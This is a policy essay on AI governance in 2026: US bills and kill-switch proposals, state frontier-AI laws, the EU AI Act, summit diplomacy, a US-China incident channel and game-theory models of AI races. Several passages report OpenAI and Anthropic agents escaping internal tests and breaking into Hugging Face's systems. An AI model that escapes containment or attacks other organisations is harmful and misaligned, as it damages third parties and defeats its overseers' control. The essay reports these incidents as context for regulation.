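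On 16 September 2026, the Republican John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. It would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. On 29 September, a Republican objection stopped a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner intends to keep trying. Also on 29 September, six executives signed the voluntary White House Accord.

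A failed request of this kind is weak evidence about support, because senators sometimes make one to draw attention to a bill they expect colleagues to block. Private negotiations are better evidence. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that by late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

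In the House, the volume of legislation is a problem. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills cleared the science committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The act would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations that the government licenses. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no state law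 contains.

Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill would then need the signature of Donald Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" two weeks before he signed the Accord. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying AI legislation can't be rushed.

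### Preemption before a replacement

Preemption is a federal rule that stops US states from making their own laws on a subject. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, put some states' federal broadband money at risk, and called for a national framework to replace them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Representative Ted Lieu's office said the next day that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws."

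The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The order may still have discouraged states that were considering stricter rules, but this effect is hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

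Wiener called it "absurd" that the administration wanted to stop states from acting while doing nothing itself. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would partly meet that objection by replacing state rules with federal ones. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, it would preempt state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use AI. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan's office circulated a summary under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, but no bill text had followed by late November.

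Whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling now matters more than preemption itself. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones but would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a maximum. Wiener has proposed SB 53 as a good national standard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without stronger means of checking compliance, California must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Making SB 53 the federal minimum would at least extend existing duties to developers outside the three states, but making it the maximum would hold the law at a point that California has already decided to move beyond.

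### The case for fewer rules, and for one

Companies have good reasons to want a single rule. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so conflicting state laws would apply to the same product. The three state laws are similar but not identical. Once all their reporting duties are in force, a single incident could start a 15-day deadline in California and 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that would help judge claims about bioweapons or cyberattacks. A federal statute could therefore be simpler and stronger than the state laws, as the FRONTIER Act's suspension power suggests. But a floor gives up some of the uniformity that makes a federal rule attractive, while a ceiling depends on Congress getting the standard right and keeping it up to date.

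Opponents of heavy regulation also argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards will matter most in three years, and that a statute is slow to correct. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, predicts that companies would meet the government's requirement and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety", which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thinks officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to end an emergency with it. The article compares AI with commercial drones, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork made the rules look safe but left the United States without much of a drone industry. Paul worries that a loosely written mandate might cover search engines or the software that doctors use to check prescriptions.

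Paul's objection is largely about drafting, and the thresholds in the House bill and the state laws already answer much of it. Thierer's objection is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that companies compete on safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies that can allow them to do less on safety if a rival is careless. Current state laws also leave the choice of safeguards mostly to the developer, so they are less likely than a detailed technical mandate to freeze today's methods. The argument from ignorance carries more weight against more demanding laws.

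### Europe's two timetables

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and its parts take effect on different dates. Its rules for general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

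EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These rules cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and some uses in policing and migration. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The delay mainly affects the civil-society groups concerned with present harms.

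The first serious test of the new powers concerns the summer's break-ins. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an inquiry by the Commission's AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)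 still described the investigations as planned.

The legal dispute is about when the Act starts to apply to a model. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, and to report serious incidents. The Commission could argue that a company which already sells such models in Europe failed in that duty when its internal tests went wrong. The timing may also be disputed, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. If the lawyers' interpretation is accepted, the Act will do little to regulate models during the stage at which these accidents happened.

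### Laws that already bind

Evidence from Europe and the American states counts against the bleakest view. In Europe, two companies had to answer a regulator's questions within four months of the first disclosure. In California, SB 53 gives a developer's published framework legal force, so a developer that breaks it risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation. The state also receives incident reports and quarterly risk summaries that no government could previously demand. The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

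Older laws have also proved useful. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, legal theories that long predate frontier AI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a year earlier that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His suit partly supports Thierer's side, since the state acted without waiting for a new statute. It also shows the limits of such laws, because Bonta sued only after the models had attacked another company, and a court has yet to decide whether he is right.

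Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that it passed with votes from both parties and had support from industry as well as safety advocates. But the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, and the requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028.

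California has since begun to bring its dates forward. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, one of which requires auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires any developer to get an audit. Nine days later he issued an order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also contemplates a kill switch that the government can verify and the placement of accredited auditors inside frontier companies. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. A public accident can evidently speed up lawmaking, at least in a state that already has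 a law to build on.

### What a year's delay amounts to

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a law that takes a year from introduction to its start date would apply to models with time horizons roughly ten times longer (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) than those its drafters had in mind. The Illinois audits start about eighteen months after the governor's signature, which allows about five doublings, or a factor of 32.

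These results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's older estimate of seven months gives a factor of only 3.3 over a year. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a large share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

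A time horizon is also measured at a success rate of only 50%, and many jobs need a much higher one. In January one of the original study's main authors wrote a note for METR (2026) on common misreadings. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over. The author still stood by the long-run trend, which is more reliable than any single estimate because it spans several orders of magnitude. The speed comparison depends only on that trend.

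Gains on tests may also not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. The models do worse on tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Yet OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed only 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

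OpenAI's figures still show fast improvement. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate therefore at least doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have grown nearly fourfold. Legislators who distrust the tenfold figure would still have to plan for models that change substantially while a bill is in committee.

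How much this matters depends on what the law requires. A duty to report an accident within 15 days works as well for a model with a 27-hour horizon as for one with a 3-hour horizon. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, or a threshold based on training compute, can become outdated before it takes effect. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to provide quarterly risk summaries. METR's trend implies that horizons would grow tenfold in a year and by a factor of about 1.8 in a quarter.

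## What governments have agreed with one another

Besides being slow, national laws reach only companies that do business in the country. A government that restricts its own developers also worries that developers elsewhere will overtake them. Agreements between governments are meant to address both problems. Governments have signed many texts about AI since 2023, but hardly any include a penalty for a government that ignores them.

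### From a shared worry to an agreed text

A summit declaration usually starts with the host, which picks the theme and circulates a draft. Officials from the invited governments strike out or soften what they cannot accept, and leaders or ministers endorse what is left. If the declaration requires consensus, one government can block a sentence that all the others want. Suppose a draft obliges states to stop companies from training models above some level of danger. A country with such companies will object, while a country without them may ask for a promise of access to the technology instead. Both can sign a paragraph affirming that safety and access are important.

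Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, warns that the UN's search for consensus could reduce AI negotiations to the weak terms that every country will accept. Critics made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. A broad agenda adds to the difficulty because governments can sign for reasons unrelated to dangerous models.

Most of these texts are political declarations, not treaties. Parliaments don't have to ratify them, and no inspectors visit laboratories to check compliance. A new government can drop its predecessor's promise without formally withdrawing.

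Governments can agree on binding law for AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. But negotiators made the treaty binding partly by exempting national security and letting each state decide how to apply the principles to private companies, which left out the actors that matter most for frontier AI.

### Four summits

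The British prime minister Rishi Sunak called the first AI summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier models. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including the United States and China acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they set no limit on any model.

Governments came closest to agreeing on a rule at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers agreed to work out, before the next summit in France, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign the statement. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also made in Seoul, companies promised to set their own thresholds.

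| Summit | Who signed | Main promise by governments | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | A recurring international scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement), without China | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | No agreed thresholds in Paris |
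| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or Britain | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | A foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China and Britain | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation | Voluntary projects on access and skills; Switzerland is to host the next summit |

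In Paris the French hosts widened the subject to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, and nobody was held to account for the missing thresholds. The final statement did call for AI to be safe, among other things such as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Britain declined to sign, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also refused, but on a different basis. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

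The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi, though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because everything in it was voluntary. It had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration but contained less about dangerous models.

Changes of government explain part of this shift. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. According to Chatham House, Britain's new government had pledged AI regulation but concentrated on attracting American investment, and the EU moved from safety towards competitiveness. Wider attendance also contributed. Many developing countries have no frontier developers to regulate and depend on the United States or China for the technology,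 so they put access first. A summit that ignored this reasonable priority would have attracted fewer of them, but including it meant that no later summit had Bletchley's narrow purpose.

### The safety institutes get new names

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced a government AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

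The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, under voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems for back doors and malign influence, and to guard against what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In September it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance and security. The international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

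The British institute has continued to fund alignment research, and much of the technical testing survived in both countries, so it is easy to read too much into the names. The larger loss was in the institutes' ability to work together, because a body that must help its own country's companies against foreign rules will find it harder to write common rules with other countries.

Public testing institutes also have limited funding. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Without enough staff and computing power of their own, the institutes depend on the access that developers choose to give, and governments that rely on the institutes have no independent basis for agreeing that a model is too dangerous.

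### What Washington and Beijing published in September

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but did not hold a second round before he left office. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at the time of starting talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The two teams met on AI in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

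Both governments put two results on AI from that visit in writing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, contains the same two points in almost the same words. Neither text mentions Bessent's protocol on non-state groups.

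The texts do use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government has not adopted that term in public. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" in September and again in November, when it used the American term only when reporting what Trump had said.

Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also lists an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". The agreement was not specifically about AI, and the militaries had not yet signed the memorandum.

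The United States and China have decided to create the incident channel, but the public knows very little about how it would operate. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

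These gaps would matter in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank's servers. American officials would have to decide whether that counted as an incident, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

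On 10 November, Bessent described more ambitious plans, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

### What officials said after Shenzhen

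Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The Chinese account, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI risk. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but it reports no agreement on AI and does not mention military decisions.

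The leaders also did not address AI in the declaration they issued that day with Vladimir Putin. Its four points, which Xinhua published in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. The United States had not published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg reported on it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

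The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

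These wordings would permit different things. If a general orders an offensive and drones then choose their own targets, that would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but violate the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

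The same day, Trump separately told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he did not say what they would contain or give a date. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so his statement was at least a change of tone. His administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

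In late 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower, simpler agreement that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the American think tank Brookings, traces the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. What Bessent described would cover far more weapons and decisions. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain on military AI, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, both have changed their positions since then, but China's published account does not confirm this.

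### Geneva, the UN and a British proposal

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and decisions require consensus. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

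The decision gives the talks a task and a deadline, but it leaves in place the consensus rule that held them up, so a single government can still reject the finished draft. States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, but the major military powers would probably not join.

Civilian AI has a separate UN process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can compel a government or company to do anything. Chatham House says that the UN lacks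 the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse.

The British prime minister has proposed a pact on human control of AI, but it does not yet bind anyone. Its central phrase should be easy to accept, since Xi used it in Shenzhen and Bessent's account of military AI depends on the same idea. Drafting the pact would be harder, because governments would have to decide whether control means that a person approves each important action or only that somebody can stop the system. They would also have to decide whether it covers a company's internal research, where a model may act for days with little supervision.

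### Whether a hotline leads anywhere

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are currently politically impossible for both the United States and China. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no reason to accept outside constraints. China cannot accept inspections that would give others access to confidential model weights and training methods. The institute also thinks that governments need a shared assessment of the risk before they can agree on limits, and that they increasingly disagree even about which evidence to trust. It expects durable governance to come, if at all, in response to a crisis that makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

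Supporters of smaller steps point to the Cold War. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) explains that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how badly Washington and Moscow communicated. Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending messages through a telegraph courier, and their ambassador later recalled praying that the courier would not stop on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct link in 1963. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, leaders used it to try to calm later crises, including the Six Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Lawfare argues that governments should build such a link for AI before it causes a crisis like the one in 1962.

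More demanding agreements followed. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of the hotline agreement. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they accepted the first limits on their long-range missiles. But the hotline may not have caused these agreements, because the fear left by the Cuban crisis could explain both the hotline and the test ban. The history is therefore compatible with Chatham House's view that crises produce agreements. The missile limits also came nine years after the hotline, and the same interval from 2026 would end in 2035.

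China's record with such links is a further reason for caution. Washington and Beijing have negotiated several crisis channels, but Beijing rarely uses them when a crisis occurs, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article still favours building them. It cites the calamitous results in 1950, when Washington did not check with Beijing whether to take seriously Beijing's indirect warnings that it would intervene in Korea. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes talks on AI that would draw on experience with existing arrangements, including one between the two countries' militaries on safety at sea. Regular talks would at least let officials agree on what an alert means before they have to send one.

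Governments can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. After the May summit, both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it. They could also mean different things by "human control".

The events of 2026 support Chatham House on enforceable terms, since nothing the United States and China have announced allows either to inspect the other. They count against its broader claim that rivalry has brought discussions to a standstill, and suggest that its account of American interests is incomplete. The United States can regulate American companies, but it needs China's help to stop a Chinese model from reaching terrorists or to learn quickly that a Chinese agent has escaped. China needs American help for the same reason. Either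 country could alert the other to an accident without giving it access to model weights, so China's objection to inspection does not apply. But without that access, neither could be sure that the other was reporting everything.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will staff the channel and define the incidents that require a call, without either country having to accept inspectors.

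## Why racing makes careful developers take more risk

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides want it. There is more than one explanation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the explanations imply different remedies.

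### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two companies can each race to build superintelligence now or hold back until they know how to make it safe. Winning the race is worth 1 to a company, losing it is worth −1, and a disaster lowers each company's result by 9. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner causes a disaster with a fixed probability. If both hold back, each gets 0. The structure comes from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. The table gives one company's average result for two probabilities of disaster.

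| Risk of disaster | The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Race | +0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Race | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −0.45 each, although they would each get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not help, because each company gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

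At a 20% risk, racing alone is worse than holding back together, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But if the rival races, the company does better by racing too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Holding back together and racing together are both stable outcomes.

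The point at which one game becomes the other depends on how large the prize is relative to the disaster. If W is the value of winning, D the harm from disaster and p the probability of disaster, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD. This falls below zero when p exceeds W/(W + D), which is 10% in the example. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. The post concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in principle for anyone who puts the risk above their own threshold, and that the hard part is checking and reassurance.

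That conclusion depends on a ratio nobody can measure. One reader of the post pointed out that a powerful individual might see victory as a chance to escape ageing and death, which would make W very large. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%. Cooperating in a stag hunt can also require a lot of trust. At a 20% risk, holding back is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At a 12% risk, just above the original threshold, the required likelihood rises to 81%.

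Companies may also disagree about the risk. Suppose a careful company puts it at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The rival will race whatever the careful company does, and the careful company knows this. It expects −1.80 if it races and −2.60 if it stops, so it races, even though it considers the race a terrible bet and would gladly have stopped if its rival had too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, examines a related problem called the "Saviour's Trap". The paper starts with players who hold different beliefs about the risk, and suggests that unequal spending on safety research could produce such differences.

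### How much safety a lead can buy

Real developers choose how careful to be, and some are ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard model of this situation. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

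A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up then has two options:

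- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up expects (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. To get the higher score, it must make its own safety lower than s − Δ, so it expects slightly less than s − Δ.

The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise safety to at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), which matches the paper's result.

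With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from accepting defeat. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. The teams are equally skilled and responsible in both cases, and differ only in how much they mind losing.

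Anthropic's promise to delay if no competitor is close follows a similar logic. In the model, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions unless enmity between competitors is also very low, however much it would prefer to be careful.

More teams make a small gap between the top two more likely. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader's safety then equals the gap. The capabilities of n teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 parts with the same average length, and the gap is one of those parts, so average safety is 1/(n + 1). The average risk of disaster is therefore n/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The paper's general formula gives the same result for these values.

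These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so they are not forecasts. On that scale, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of capability. Armstrong and colleagues set the scale with µ, the highest possible capability. If µ is 10, capability matters much more than dropping precautions, and their formula for two teams at full enmity gives a risk of about 10%.

### What the teams know about each other

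The paper's best-known finding is that information can make a race more dangerous. Its formulas give these risks for two teams at full enmity:

| What each team knows | Risk if µ = 1 | Risk if µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to assume it may win without cutting safety, in which case cutting it would only spoil the victory. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the teams are weak. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are close in capability will both cut safety, and this happens more often than all the teams being weak.

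The paper describes private knowledge as safer than public knowledge at full enmity, but by its formulas the two are equally risky until µ exceeds 1. At low enmity, and when skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer, so the finding does not support secrecy in general. The safest case, in which teams do not know even their own strength, is hard to create on purpose.

In this model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Its new parameter, decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 77% chance when it is 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to min(1, Δ/e).

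Luck reduces the temptation to cut corners, since a state that gives up safety may lose anyway. It also limits the finding that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, this holds only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away in the race outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

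In one of the paper's historical cases, secrecy did harm. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, because the examples were chosen to fit the model, and decisiveness is hard to measure even in hindsight.

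### The security dilemma

The teams in Armstrong's model want a prize, but states can end up in a race they don't want, purely out of fear. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. When the others respond by protecting themselves, the first state sees its fears confirmed.

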